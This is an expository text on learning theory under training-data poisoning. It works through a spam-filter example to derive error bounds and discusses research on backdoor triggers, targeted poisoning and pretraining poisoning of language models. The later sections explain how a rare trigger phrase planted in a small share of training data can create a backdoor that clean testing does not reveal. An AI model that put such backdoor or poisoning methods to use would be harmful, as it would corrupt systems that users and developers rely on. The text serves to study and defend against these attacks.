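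An attacker can reach this limit. Suppose a rival filter mislabels 200 of the clean e-mails, and the attacker reverses the labels on 100 of them. The perfect filter and the rival then each disagree with 100 of the labels, so the company has no reason to prefer either.

Under malicious noise the winner again makes at most 100 mistakes in total, but the 9,900 untouched e-mails are still a random sample of clean mail. The winner's error on them is at most 100/9,900, or 1.01%. In general, the bound is η/(1 − η). The difference of about a factor of two comes entirely from the attacker's power to choose which e-mails to remove.

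These figures do not yet allow for sampling error. Vapnik's sharper bound, which adjusts to low error rates, limits the winning model's error on clean data to about 2.7% under nasty noise and 1.6% under malicious noise.

If no filter is perfect, the same steps compare the winner with the best filter on the list. The poison can make the winner look better by η and the best filter look worse by η, so under nasty noise

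clean error of the winner ≤ clean error of the best filter + 2η + 2ε.

In the running example, the winner comes within 0.066 of the best filter, compared with 0.046 without poisoning. The company doesn't have to change its procedure, and it needs a value for η only to state the guarantee.

The loss of accuracy stays this small only if the company trains on both spam and legitimate mail. Kearns and Li also studied learners that see examples of one class alone, such as a filter built entirely from reported spam. Such a filter can recognise legitimate mail only because nothing like it appears in the reported spam, and an attacker can change that with a few false reports. They analysed rules that check whether a message has every feature on some list. With 1,000 possible features, a target error of 5% and a very small allowed probability of failure, the tolerable poisoned share is below 0.05/999,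 which is less than one e-mail in 10,000.

### Why no fixed filter can do better

A procedure more sophisticated than counting mistakes cannot improve on these figures if it outputs a fixed filter, one that always gives the same message the same label. The proof constructs two situations that call for different filters but produce the same data.

Suppose one newsletter makes up 2% of all mail, so that about 200 identical copies are in the sample. Two filters differ only on this newsletter, which one labels spam and the other labels legitimate. One of them is correct, but the company does not know which. A nasty attacker reverses the labels on half of the copies, so the company sees about 100 marked "spam" and 100 marked "legitimate" whichever filter is correct. Any fixed filter gives every copy the same label, and in one of the two situations that label is wrong for 2% of all mail, which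 is 2η. Bshouty and colleagues proved their lower bound this way.

The malicious attacker cannot relabel existing copies but can add false ones. If the newsletter makes up 1.01% of clean mail, about 100 correctly labelled copies reach the sample, and the attacker uses all 100 poisoned e-mails to send the same newsletter with the opposite label. The two labels again appear equally often, so the unavoidable error is η/(1 − η). Kearns and Li proved this limit for almost any set of models, using a slightly more elaborate construction that treats the two classes separately. Their rule of thumb is that, to be 90% accurate, a learner can tolerate errors in less than about 10% of its data.

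More data cannot help, since a larger sample from either situation would look just as balanced. Even getting close to the limit takes many examples. In *Sample-efficient strategies for learning in the presence of noise*, Cesa-Bianchi, Dichterman and colleagues (1999) proved that reaching a target error e requires at least on the order of e/Δ² + d/Δ examples, where d is the VC dimension and Δ is how far the noise rate η lies below the highest rate at which that target is possible. With η at 1%, lowering the target from 1.5% to 1.1% multiplies the first term by about twenty and the second by about five.

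### Randomised predictions

The lower bound for fixed filters does not apply to a learner that randomises its predictions. When the evidence about the newsletter is evenly split, such a learner could toss a coin each time a copy arrives. It would then be wrong on half the copies in both situations, instead of on all of them in one. *Randomized Hypotheses and Minimum Disagreement Hypothesis for Learning with Noise* used this idea to tolerate slightly more malicious noise than any fixed predictor can. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues showed that randomised predictors cannot get their error below ½·η/(1 − η). With a reasonable number of examples, the researchers could reach only 6/7 of η/(1 − η), and to reach one half they needed a sample larger than the number of possible inputs.

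Blanc (2026) closed that gap in *Robust Learning with Optimal Error*. The method looks for a randomised predictor. For every filter c on the list, the predictor's expected number of mistakes on the e-mails that c gets right must be at most half the number of e-mails that c gets wrong.

This property applies to the perfect filter, which gets at most 100 e-mails wrong, all of them poisoned. The predictor therefore makes at most 50 expected mistakes on the e-mails that the perfect filter gets right, which include all 9,900 clean ones. Its error on clean e-mails is at most 50/9,900, or 0.51%, which is half of η/(1 − η). The company does not need to know which filter is perfect, because the property holds for all the filters at once.

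To show that such a predictor exists, Blanc treats the search as a game in which the learner picks a predictor and an opponent picks the filter c. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, the learner has a randomised choice that works against every filter if it can meet the condition on average against every weighted mixture of filters that it knows in advance. Knowing the mixture makes the task much easier because the learner can see how the mixture votes on each e-mail. If 60% of the weight votes "spam", the condition holds on average as long as the learner answers "spam" with a probability between 67% and 75%. If the vote is tied, the probability must be exactly one half.

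The learner can produce suitable probabilities by drawing seven filters at random according to their weights and following the majority, except that with probability 3/19 it follows just one of them. When 60% of the vote is for "spam", this gives "spam" about 69% of the time. The predictor is built from simple combinations of the original filters, which limits the number of examples it needs. Blanc also gives a fast way to find the weights. It repeatedly adds the filter for which the condition fails worst, and each round requires only one ordinary run of empirical risk minimisation.

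The same predictor has an error of at most 3η/2 under nasty noise. It is expected to make at most 50 mistakes on the 9,900 surviving e-mails, and at worst it is wrong on all 100 that the attacker removed, for a total of 150 in 10,000.

Blanc proves that this is also the best possible, using an attack roughly like the following. Two newsletters, A and B, have 100 copies each in the clean sample, and every other message appears once. The attacker replaces all the copies of A with 99 copies of B and one copy of A, all with the wrong label. The learner can only toss a coin on B, which adds 0.5 percentage points to its error rate. A now looks like thousands of other messages that appear once, so the learner cannot tell that it is common and mislabelled, which adds another 1 percentage point.

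A company that knew how often each message occurs in ordinary mail would notice that A had almost vanished. Blanc shows that this knowledge lowers the achievable error to η, and that a company can get the knowledge from a trustworthy sample of unlabelled mail, although no fast algorithm for this case is known. The table gives the best achievable errors when some model in the set is perfect on clean data and the sample is very large.

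| What the attacker can do | Best fixed predictor | Best randomised predictor | With η = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace randomly selected examples (malicious noise) | η/(1 − η) | ½·η/(1 − η) | 1.01% and 0.51% |
| Replace chosen examples (nasty noise) | 2η | 3η/2 | 2% and 1.5% |
| Replace chosen examples, when the learner knows the distribution of unlabelled inputs | 2η | η | 2% and 1% |
| Change labels only | 2η | η | 2% and 1% |

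These results answer the question about malicious noise that Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues had left open. For nasty noise, Bshouty and colleagues had placed the best randomised error between η and 2η, and these results show that it equals neither. Blanc also argues that the older lower bounds are less worrying than they look, since they depend on a single very common input. Where no input is common, a randomised predictor can be converted into a fixed one with about the same error.

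Randomisation improves the guarantee, but only with a lot of data. There are about 2 × 10¹⁷ possible seven-way votes among 1,000 filters, so the union bound has a larger error term for the votes than for the filters alone. With 10,000 e-mails under malicious noise, Vapnik's bound guarantees a clean error of about 1.7% for the randomised predictor, slightly worse than the 1.6% for plain empirical risk minimisation. With a million e-mails, it guarantees about 0.58% for the randomised predictor and 1.06% for plain empirical risk minimisation.

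### How much the choice of noise model matters

Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, asked whether an attacker who can choose what to replace can do more damage than these small factors suggest. If the learner has unlimited computing time, the attacker can't, because searching the whole model set for the model with the fewest mistakes loses accuracy in proportion to η under both kinds of noise. A list of 1,000 filters is short enough to search, so the question matters only for model sets that are far too large for this.

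For such sets, if a fast algorithm achieves an error of τ under malicious noise for every distribution of inputs, then another fast algorithm achieves about τ(1 − η) + η under nasty noise. Setting τ = η/(1 − η) gives 2η, and half that τ gives 3η/2, the same figures as in the table.

If the learner has to succeed on only one known distribution, the gap between malicious and nasty noise can be arbitrarily large for fast algorithms. Blanc and colleagues prove this assuming that one-way functions exist, which are functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert and on which much of cryptography rests. Under that assumption, for any ratio, say 100, there is a class of rules that a fast algorithm can learn well under malicious noise at some rate, while no fast algorithm reaches even 51% accuracy under nasty noise at a hundredth of that rate. These classes are built from cryptographic components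 for the proof, and nothing suggests that spam filters resemble them. They do show that the theorem limiting accuracy loss to an amount proportional to the poisoned share, which holds for exhaustive search, does not automatically extend to fast learning algorithms.

Blanc and colleagues identify a broad family of algorithms for which the gap stays small. These algorithms ignore contradictory examples, meaning that their output doesn't change when the same input is added twice, once with each label. For them, nasty noise at just under half the rate of malicious noise is no harder to handle. Empirical risk minimisation belongs to this family because a contradictory pair adds exactly one mistake to every model's count, which doesn't change the ranking.

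### Loss of clean quality in language models

The argument that 1% of the examples can shift an average by at most 1% does not apply to language models, because developers do not train them by searching a finite list of models and the usual loss for predicting text has no upper limit. Experiments are therefore needed to find how clean performance falls as the poisoned share grows. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, measured this by training models with 135 million to 1.29 billion parameters from scratch.

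The clean data were web pages from a public collection called C4. The experimenters inserted poisoned sequences at random positions between documents until these sequences made up a chosen share of all tokens, the word fragments that such models process. Each sequence imitated a chat in which the user's message contained one unusual character ten times. The reply was gibberish made from random bytes in some runs and a French translation of the opening of an English document in others. The experimenters removed no clean documents, so they were like the stranger who can add mail but not delete it.

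For each poisoned model they trained a clean twin with the same architecture, amount of text and training schedule. They then compared the two on held-out clean text, using perplexity, a standard measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token, on which lower is better. The relative increase in perplexity fitted a power law,

increase ≈ C · ηᵃ,

where the exponent a was not a whole number. Both C and a changed with the size of the model and with how long it had trained.

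The damage is proportional to the poisoned share only if the exponent a is 1, in which case halving the share halves the damage. If a is 2, halving the share cuts the damage to a quarter. If a is below 1, small shares do more harm than proportionality would suggest. According to Halder and colleagues, the exponent starts near 1 early in training, then falls in the smaller models and rises above 1 in the larger ones.

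A smooth theory of training would predict an exponent of 2. Suppose a model has one adjustable number θ, its clean loss is θ²/2, and the loss on poisoned data is (θ − 1)²/2. Training on clean data alone gives θ = 0. Training on a mixture with poisoned share η minimises the weighted average of the two losses, which gives θ = η. The clean loss is then η²/2. The model has moved in proportion to η, but it started at the bottom of a valley, where the ground is flat, so a small step raises the loss only by the square of its length. Halder and colleagues prove the same for any number of parameters, provided that the losses are smooth and the clean optimum is a proper minimum with upward curvature in every direction. (Choosing from a list of filters is not smooth in this sense, because the winner changes abruptly from one filter to another.)

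They explain the other exponents by starting from heavy-tailed data, in which rare examples carry much of the information. They study a regression model that clips extreme values to limit their influence. Raising the clipping level preserves more of the rare clean signal but also gives each poisoned example more influence. The best level depends on η, and that dependence produces fractional exponents.

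In this model the exponent also depends on how much data there is per parameter. For one choice of tail, it is 1 when data are plentiful and 0.5 when the number of parameters grows in proportion to the number of examples. Each parameter then sees only a handful of clean examples, so a single poisoned one can dominate it. With an exponent of 0.5, cutting the poisoned share from 1% to 0.01% would reduce the damage by a factor of ten rather than a hundred. This is the theory's most serious qualification of the view, because it applies to the small shares at which one would expect poisoning to be harmless.

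It is uncertain whether large language models behave this way. Halder and colleagues suggest that stopping training after a finite time has an effect like clipping, but they say that this rests on modelling hypotheses and that behaviour at very small shares needs more experiments. They tested larger poisoned shares than studies of targeted attacks use. Their experiments are good evidence that clean quality declines in a regular way over the range tested, but weaker evidence about smaller shares.

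### An average over clean data

Kearns and Li note that a learner may in effect ignore inputs that are extremely unlikely under the clean distribution. Halder and colleagues put a trigger in every poisoned sequence, but their power law describes perplexity on clean text, and they say they do not measure whether a targeted backdoor works.

A filter can have a low average error and still be wrong about every message of one kind. In the attack that proves the malicious-noise limit, the company's filter has a clean error of only 1.01%, yet it is wrong about every copy of one newsletter and right about everything else. Those mistakes noticeably raise the average only because the newsletter is common. If an attacker instead uses a phrase that almost no clean e-mail contains, the filter can be wrong about every message with that phrase and still satisfy every bound in this section.

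## The view that average error is the wrong thing to bound

The bound still holds under poisoning, with a small correction, but on this view it limits the wrong quantity, the average error on ordinary mail. An attacker with a backdoor cares only about messages that carry the trigger.

### From average error to error on triggered inputs

Suppose triggered inputs make up a fraction p of clean mail, and the filter mislabels a fraction q of them. Those mistakes alone add p·q to its risk. If the company knows that the risk is at most R, then p·q ≤ R, and therefore

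error on triggered inputs ≤ R/p.

With R = 0.03, the limit is 6% for a kind of message that makes up half of clean mail, and 30% for one that makes up a tenth. At p = 0.03 the limit reaches 100%, so it no longer restricts the error rate. For an odd phrase that occurs in one clean e-mail in 10,000, the limit is 0.03/0.0001 = 300, although an error rate cannot exceed 1. If the phrase never occurs in clean mail, p is zero and there is no limit, because the filter's answers on such messages do not affect its risk.

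To lower the limit on the error rate to 5% for e-mails containing the phrase that occurs once in 10,000 e-mails, the company would have to show that the filter's risk is at most 0.000005. By the bound for flawless models, that takes about two million clean e-mails with no mistakes. If 1% of the training e-mails are poisoned, no amount of data is enough, because in the worst case the attacker can force a clean error of η/(1 − η), or 1.01%, on any fixed filter. A guarantee that covers the worst case therefore cannot rule out that the filter misclassifies every message of a kind that makes up less than about 1% of clean mail.

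Testing on clean mail leaves the same gap, because a clean test set of 10,000 e-mails contains, on average, only one message with the phrase.

The fraction p also describes ordinary mail, before the attacker starts to use the backdoor. If triggered advertisements grow to a tenth of incoming mail and the filter passes all of them, its overall error rises from 3% to 12.7%. The bound still holds, because it covers only clean mail. The company could define risk over a distribution with more triggered mail, but it would need to know the trigger to do so.

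### A trigger in an unused direction

Whether a backdoor can exist depends on the model set. Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, worked out when a set allows one. One of their examples is a spam filter whose trigger is a small mark, such as an invisible pixel or a special character.

A patch function represents the trigger by turning any input into its triggered version. The patch must not change the correct label, so an advertisement with the mark is still an advertisement. Without this condition, an attack could count as successful if it rewrote spam into legitimate mail, which the filter should pass.

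Their setting has two labels, neither very rare, and some model in the set is perfect on clean data. The learner uses empirical risk minimisation. The attacker knows the clean distribution and the perfect model, and chooses a patch, a target label (here "legitimate") and a number m. The attacker then draws m random spam messages, patches them, labels them "legitimate" and adds them to the clean sample.

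The attack must meet two conditions. First, some model in the set must fit the whole training sample, clean and poisoned, without a mistake. Second, however many clean e-mails the company collects, the model it selects must, with probability at least 1 − δ, have an attack success rate close to 1. The attacker also wants a low clean error, so that nobody becomes suspicious, but needs no further condition for this. The selected model makes no mistakes on the clean e-mails, so with enough of them the ordinary bound guarantees that its clean error is low. As Manoj and Blum point out, neither training accuracy nor accuracy on clean test data reveals the backdoor in this case.

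Their main example is a linear filter, which gives every feature a weight, adds up the weights of the features in a message, and labels the message spam if the total is positive. Suppose that no clean e-mail contains a certain phrase. The clean data place no constraint on that phrase's weight. If the totals for ordinary mail lie between −5 and 5, and the phrase has a weight of −10, adding it to even the most blatant advertisement lowers the total from 5 to −5, while the totals of all clean e-mails stay the same.

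The unused direction can also be a combination of features. If two words always appear together in clean mail, only the sum of their weights affects how clean messages are scored, but the difference between the weights also affects the score of a message with just one of the words. In general, the clean data span an s-dimensional subspace of a d-dimensional space, with s smaller than d, and the trigger adds a fixed vector perpendicular to that subspace.

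In the theorem, the company needs on the order of (V + ln(1/δ))/ε₁ clean examples to keep the clean error at most ε₁, where V is the VC dimension of the model set. The attacker needs on the order of (V + ln(1/δ))/ε₂ poisoned examples to keep the attacker's error at most ε₂. Both bounds have the same form as the one for flawless models, with V in place of ln K. The number of poisoned examples needed does not depend on the number of clean ones, so in this setting the poisoned share can be vanishingly small.

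The attacker may not need to know which directions the clean data use, because a random direction is almost at right angles to all of them when the space has many more dimensions than the data fill. If the data fill 100 of 10,000 dimensions, the part of a random vector of length 1 that lies in those 100 dimensions has length about √(100/10,000) = 0.1. The margin is the smallest distance between a clean example and the perfect model's dividing surface. As long as this part of the vector is shorter than the margin, adding the vector does not change any correct label. Manoj and Blum prove that a random trigger then works with high probability.

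These attacks rely on a learner that accepts any model with the fewest training errors. A learner with more prior knowledge can sometimes detect or filter out the poisoned examples, as the same paper shows.

### Memorisation capacity

The linear filter is vulnerable because it can learn the correct rule for ordinary mail together with an arbitrary rule for messages that never occur there. Manoj and Blum measure this ability by memorisation capacity. The capacity is the largest k for which there are k separate groups of inputs such that, for every way of assigning one label to each group, the set contains a model that gives those labels and still agrees with the perfect model on clean data with probability 1.

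The linear filter's capacity is at least d − s, one for each unused direction. Capacity can never exceed the VC dimension, because picking one input from each of the k groups gives k points that the set of models can label in every possible way. Labelling k groups in every way takes 2^k different models, so a list of 1,000 filters has a capacity of at most nine.

Two theorems connect capacity to backdoors. If the capacity is at least 1, counting only groups that the attacker's permitted patches can produce, a successful attack exists. With capacity k, the attacker can plant k backdoors with different triggers at once. If the capacity is zero, no attack meets the conditions, and the reason depends on how likely triggered spam is under the clean distribution. If the set of all triggered spam has positive probability, a model that passes nearly all of it has a clean error of nearly that probability,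 so its clean error cannot be arbitrarily low. If the set has probability zero, the existence of a model that passes all of it and is otherwise correct would mean that the capacity is at least 1, not zero.

A disc gives an example of zero capacity. Let the clean data be spread over the whole disc, and let each model be a straight line through the centre, with spam on one side and legitimate mail on the other. Turning the correct line by any angle changes the labels in two wedges, both containing clean data. No other line agrees with the correct one on all clean data, so these models have no spare capacity for a backdoor. Manoj and Blum prove this for linear models on convex bodies of any dimension, excluding points exactly on the correct boundary.

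However, zero capacity gives only limited protection. On a disc with evenly spread data, a line turned by 1.8 degrees has a clean error of only 1%, but it misclassifies every point in the two wedges between it and the true boundary. A patch that moves spam into the wedge on the spam side would get it past the filter. The theorem excludes this attack only because it requires an attack to succeed at every level of clean error, however low. A company that tolerates a clean error of 1% must again rely on the ratio R/p.

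Clean data that cover the whole space are not enough either. Suppose inputs are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and the correct label changes once, at 0.5. If the model set allows five label changes, a model can also reverse the label at two single points, because each reversal takes two changes. Single points have probability zero, so its clean error is still zero. More generally, if the correct rule has s changes and the set allows d, the capacity is at least (d − s)/2, rounded down.

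### When the attacker knows the message in advance

An attacker who wants the filter to block one particular bid does not need a trigger, because the bid is an ordinary message. The attacker's advantage is knowing which message the company will receive.

Under nasty noise, the attacker must choose one poisoned sample, and the company then judges the resulting filter on all clean mail. An attacker who knows the next message can prepare a different poisoned sample for each possible message. The relevant error rate is then the fraction of clean messages for which some permitted alteration of the sample makes the filter misclassify the message. That fraction can be close to 1 even if each resulting filter is accurate on average.

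*Learning and certification under instance-targeted poisoning* (Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody, 2021) gives a geometric example. The clean data lie on two horizontal circles, one directly above the other. Points on the upper circle are spam and those on the lower are legitimate. The models are planes through the point halfway between the two centres. To attack a target point on the upper circle, the attacker reverses the labels on a short arc around it and on the diametrically opposite arc of the lower circle. A plane tilted steeply enough to cut off just these two arcs fits the altered labels perfectly, so empirical risk minimisation chooses a plane that misclassifies the target.

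With η = 1%, the two arcs can together hold two thirds of 1% of the data, so the tilted plane that cuts off exactly these arcs has a clean error of only 0.67%, or about 67 e-mails in 10,000. But the attacker could have done the same to any other point on either circle, so an attacker who knows the target succeeds almost every time.

Gao and colleagues prove that every learner has this weakness if it can get its error far below the poisoned share when given enough clean data. When the data are spread evenly over a sphere in d dimensions, a poisoned share on the order of 1/√d is enough, because most points then lie very close to any given plane through the centre. In their experiments with nearest-neighbour methods, logistic regression and two kinds of neural network, the more accurate methods were often easier to attack. They suggest that models that memorise their data may be more exposed,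 but two standard remedies for memorisation, dropout and L2 regularisation, did not help.

They also prove a positive result for the case where the number b of poisoned examples grows more slowly than n. The learner splits the sample into about √(bn) groups, trains one model on each and combines their predictions by vote. With a million e-mails and b = 100, there are 10,000 groups of 100. The attacker can affect at most 100 groups, or 1% of the votes, while each model still trains on 100 e-mails. With only 10,000 e-mails, there would be 1,000 groups of ten, and the attacker could affect a tenth of the votes.

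The vote comes with a certificate for each message. If 700 of 1,000 models answer "spam", changing fewer than 200 training e-mails cannot overturn the majority, because each e-mail affects only one model. The certificate does not show that the answer is correct.

### The price when the poisoned share stays fixed

Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues (2022), in *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning*, asked what is possible when the attacker controls a fixed share η of the training data. In their analysis, the error under a targeted attack is at most the learner's ordinary error plus the fraction of messages on which altering that share could change its answer. The usual bound limits only the ordinary error. It does not limit the second term, which measures how unstable the learner is. Stability alone is not enough either, since a filter that answers "legitimate" to every message is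 perfectly stable.

If some model in the set is perfect on clean data, the best achievable error is on the order of dη, where d is the VC dimension. The learner that achieves it also takes a vote, but over groups whose size depends on η. In the running example there are 700 groups of about 14 e-mails, and the attacker can reach at most 100 of them, a seventh of the votes. For the majority to be wrong, at least a sixth of the models must have been wrong before the attack. By Markov's inequality, the fraction of messages on which this happens is at most six times the models' average error. With a suitable learning method that average is at most 7dη, so the error under attack is at most 42dη.

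An example with newsletters shows where the factor d comes from. Suppose eight newsletters each make up 0.5% of clean mail, and the list contains filters that label these eight in every possible way. Each newsletter has about 50 copies in the sample, so an attacker with 100 alterations can reverse the labels on all copies of any one of them. If the attacker knows which newsletter comes next, a learner that follows the labels will get it wrong. A learner that ignores the labels has no other information and will be wrong half the time on average. All eight newsletters, or 4% of mail, are therefore vulnerable. An attacker who doesn't know which newsletter comes next has to divide the 100 alterations among them. Reversing half the copies of a newsletter takes 25, so at most four newsletters, or 2% of mail, are at risk.

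The vote is consistent with the example of the two circles, in which any fixed share of poisoned data is enough for the attack to succeed, because the two results cover different learners. Each model in the vote is trained on only about 14 e-mails, however large the sample is, so most of the training sets contain no example of a pattern that occurs in a third of 1% of mail. As a result, neither the attacker's arc nor genuine patterns of the same size affect the vote. In the theorem of Gao and colleagues, a learner is vulnerable if its error falls to zero on clean data, and the vote's error need not do so.

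The bound 42dη is a weak practical guarantee. With η = 1%, it is 42% for d = 1, and from d = 3 it exceeds 100% and so guarantees nothing. The proven lower limit is dη/32, up to a ceiling of 1%. The two differ by a factor of more than a thousand, and Hanneke and colleagues leave closing the gap as an open problem. Their results establish how the damage grows, but not how large it is in a given case.

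### The poisoned coin

Poisoning does more damage if no model is perfect. The simplest case is the earlier example of the fair coin, in which the attacker knows the toss to be predicted and the two models are "always heads" and "always tails". The number of heads in 10,000 tosses is rarely more than 100 above or below 5,000, so an attacker who can alter 100 tosses can nearly always tip the majority. A learner who follows the majority is again wrong about 98% of the time, as when the attacker shifts the coin's bias by 0.01.

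Other deterministic rules have the same weakness. A sensible rule predicts tails when the coin almost always lands tails, and heads when it almost always lands heads. At some bias in between, it predicts each side on about half of all samples. Near that bias, an attacker can reverse the prediction on almost every sample by altering a few multiples of √n tosses. The poisoned share needed is on the order of 1/√n, which is 0.1% for a million tosses, and it falls as the sample grows.

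Hanneke and colleagues used this argument to prove that an attacker can force any deterministic learner to at least twice the risk of the best model. For a nearly fair coin, that means the learner is wrong almost always. Deterministic learners can still achieve a constant multiple of the best model's risk, plus a term of order dη. The constant cannot be below 2, but the bound is still useful when the best model is very accurate.

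Random sampling removes the tipping point. If the learner picks 101 of the 10,000 tosses at random and follows their majority, only one of the 101 is poisoned on average, and one altered toss seldom changes the majority. The learner is wrong about 58% of the time instead of 98%. In general, a random subsample of about 1/η tosses limits the excess error (the error beyond that of the best model) to the order of √η.

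Chornomaz and colleagues prove that no learner can do fundamentally better. A learner that does well without poisoning must mostly predict tails when the probability of heads is √η below one half, and mostly heads when it is √η above. For η = 1%, these probabilities are 0.4 and 0.6. If the learner's probability of predicting heads rises from near 0 to near 1 over the ten steps of width 0.02 between them, it must rise by about 0.1 on at least one step. The attacker chooses a coin whose bias lies in the middle of that step, then shifts the bias down by 0.01 if the toss to be predicted is heads and up by 0.01 if it is tails. This adds about five percentage points to the learner's error, and the same argument gives an excess of order √η for any small η.

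A model set with VC dimension d contains a problem with d separate coins. Only about n/d of the n tosses are of the coin that matters, so an attacker who uses the whole budget on that coin controls a share dη of its tosses. The excess error then becomes √(dη). The attacker must choose the coins' biases at random, or the learner could infer one coin's bias from the others. More data does not remove this excess, because for every learning rule, one fixed distribution lets the attacker force an excess of this order at infinitely many sample sizes.

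### Choosing filters at random

Chornomaz and colleagues reach this rate with a learner that chooses its model at random, favouring accurate ones. For a finite list of filters, the learner gives a filter with empirical error v the weight e^(−tv), then picks each filter with probability proportional to its weight. A large t makes the choice close to empirical risk minimisation, and a small t makes it close to uniformly random.

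Consider first the accuracy that the lottery costs. Let W be the sum of the K weights. For a filter chosen this way, the expected value of e^(tv) is K/W, because each filter contributes e^(tv) · e^(−tv)/W = 1/W. The best filter, with empirical error v*, contributes e^(−tv*) to W on its own, so K/W is at most K · e^(tv*). The exponential curve bends upwards, so e raised to the average of tv is no larger than the average of e^(tv). Taking logarithms gives

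average empirical error ≤ v* + (ln K)/t.

Suppose the attacker alters a share η of the sample. Each filter's empirical error changes by at most η, so its weight changes by a factor between e^(−tη) and e^(tη). For any message, the odds of "spam" are the total weight of the filters that answer "spam" divided by the total weight of the others. Those odds change by a factor of at most e^(2tη), so their logarithm changes by at most 2tη. A probability changes by at most a quarter of the change in its log-odds, so the attacker can shift the probability of a wrong answer by at most tη/2.

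The total price is (ln K)/t + tη/2. It is smallest at t = √(2 ln K/η), where it equals

√(2η ln K).

The paper's own result for finite sets has the same form with a larger constant. With t = √(ln K/η), its bound is the sum of √(η ln K) for lost accuracy, 4√(η ln K) for instability, and a term for sampling error. The constant is larger mainly because the proof adds up the changes filter by filter instead of tracking the odds.

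In the running example, the paper's constants give 5√(η ln K) = 1.3, which is vacuous, while √(2η ln K) is 0.37. Sampling error adds 2ε = 0.046, because the target message was independent of the clean sample before the attacker altered it. If the best filter has a risk of 3%, an attacker who knows the next message can make the learner's answer wrong at most about 45% of the time, which is a poor guarantee for a spam filter but not a vacuous one.

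The attacker gains nothing from seeing the learner's random numbers if the learner draws one number r between 0 and 1 and answers "spam" whenever the weighted probability of "spam" is at least r. If the attacker can lower that probability from 0.60 to 0.50, the answer changes only if r lies between the two, which has a probability of 10%.

Chornomaz and colleagues first reduce an infinite set to a finite list, using a small random subsample that probably contains no poison. The resulting excess is √(dη) up to logarithmic factors. The constants are again far apart, at 36 in the upper bound and 1/36 in the lower one.

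### Repaired guarantees at a higher price

Someone who thinks poisoning reduces accuracy in proportion to its share can accept all of these results and cite most of them as support, because they are error bounds that hold under poisoning and shrink to the ordinary bound as η goes to zero. The table compares how much poisoning adds to each bound for large samples.

| What the attacker knows | Error if some model is perfect on clean data | Excess error if none is |
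|---|---|---|
| Not the next message | At most 2η | At most 2η |
| The next message | Order of dη | Order of √(dη), with a randomised learner |

The price is no longer always proportional to the share, and under the square root small shares do disproportionate damage.

This reply does not fully answer the argument about triggers. The guarantees for known messages still average over clean messages, so they bound how many clean messages are vulnerable. If triggered inputs are rare enough, all of them could be among the vulnerable ones, and dividing the bound by p again gives a useless limit.

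But in the stability half of the argument for random choice, the limit of tη/2 applies to every message separately, including one with a phrase that no clean e-mail contains. Suppose 100 filters are equally accurate on clean mail, but ten of them pass any message with the attacker's phrase. After the attacker replaces 100 random e-mails with triggered advertisements labelled "legitimate", those ten have an error rate one percentage point lower than the rest on the training data. Empirical risk minimisation is then certain to choose one of them. With t = 30, which minimises the total error bound for 100 filters, random choice picks one of them 13% of the time, up from 10% before the attack. No other use of 100 alterations could raise this above 17%.

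So the backdoors that Manoj and Blum describe depend on how the company chooses its filter as well as on which filters it has. Choosing at random limits what the poison can change, but it doesn't ensure that the chosen filter handles messages containing the phrase correctly. If most of the accurate filters already pass such messages, the chosen one usually will too. More data shrinks the ordinary gap, but it doesn't shrink the term that poisoning adds to the bound, √(2η ln K), while the poisoned share stays the same. At a share of 1%, this term exceeds 1 for any set whose models take more than about 72 bits to describe.

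## The view that the bound applies to the poisoned examples themselves

The company can prove little about e-mails with the attacker's phrase, because ordinary mail contains almost none of them. The attacker has put 100 of them into the training data. If those 100 are a random sample of the triggered e-mails the attacker will send later, the finite-set theorem applies to them, with m = 100 in place of n = 10,000, and limits how often the backdoor fails to fire. On this view, the theorem still holds under poisoning and explains why a backdoor works on messages the model has never seen.

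### The attacker's guarantee

Suppose the attacker writes a program that generates advertisements containing the phrase. The attacker adds the first 100 to the training data with the label "legitimate" and sends later ones once the filter is in use. All of them are independent draws from the same distribution. The attacker wants the filter to classify every one as "legitimate", so an error occurs when the filter blocks one. A filter's risk on this distribution is the attacker's error, which is one minus the attack success rate.

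The engineers fixed their 1,000 filters without regard to these messages, so the finite-set bound applies. With probability at least 1 − δ, every filter satisfies

attacker's error ≤ error on the poisoned e-mails + √((ln K + ln(1/δ))/(2m)).

For the running example, the last term is √(9.9/200), or about 0.22. If the chosen filter gives all 100 poisoned e-mails the label the attacker wants, it will block at most 22% of later poisoned e-mails. The sharper bound for flawless models lowers this limit to 9.9/100, or about 10%.

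The formula does not include the 9,900 clean e-mails. It also leaves out the company's method of choosing a filter, because the bound covers all 1,000 filters at once. The method affects the limit only through the chosen filter's error on the poisoned e-mails. If that filter blocks 40 of the 100 poisoned e-mails, the limit is 62%, which gives the attacker little assurance.

The table gives the limits for a filter that fits every poisoned e-mail, with K = 1,000 and δ = 0.05. Limits of 1 or more are vacuous.

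| Poisoned e-mails (m) | Limit from the general bound | Limit from the bound for flawless models |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2 | 9.9 |
| 10 | 0.70 | 0.99 |
| 25 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| 50 | 0.31 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| 200 | 0.16 | 0.05 |

### Backdoors as memorised elements

Wang and colleagues developed this argument for text classifiers. They build on research into memorisation in language models, which had mostly concerned whole training examples. For instance, a model might complete a private address when given the words that preceded it. Models memorise an example more readily if the training data contain several copies of it. Wang and colleagues treat a backdoor as the memorisation of a single element (a word, phrase, sentence structure or writing style) that many different examples share. In their illustration, the meaningless word "tf" appears in film reviews that have nothing else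 in common, and the model learns to connect it with the label "positive".

They say that a model has memorised the trigger with strength β if adding the trigger makes the model give the target label with probability at least β, for any input that lacks the trigger and does not already get that label. They also define an element's duplication frequency as the number N of training examples that contain it, divided by the size of the training set. In the running example it is 100/10,000, or 1%, provided that no clean e-mail contains the phrase.

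They prove that the upper bound on the model's error on unseen triggered inputs falls as the trigger's duplication frequency rises. Here, any answer other than the attacker's counts as an error.

To prove this, they collect the N training examples that contain the trigger, all of which carry the attacker's label, and treat them as random draws from all possible inputs that contain the trigger. They then assume that the model comes from a finite set, and apply Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound as in the ordinary derivation. The result is the attacker's guarantee above, with N in place of m. The formula uses the number of poisoned examples, whereas the theorem refers to their share of the training set. The two rise together if the size of the training set is fixed.

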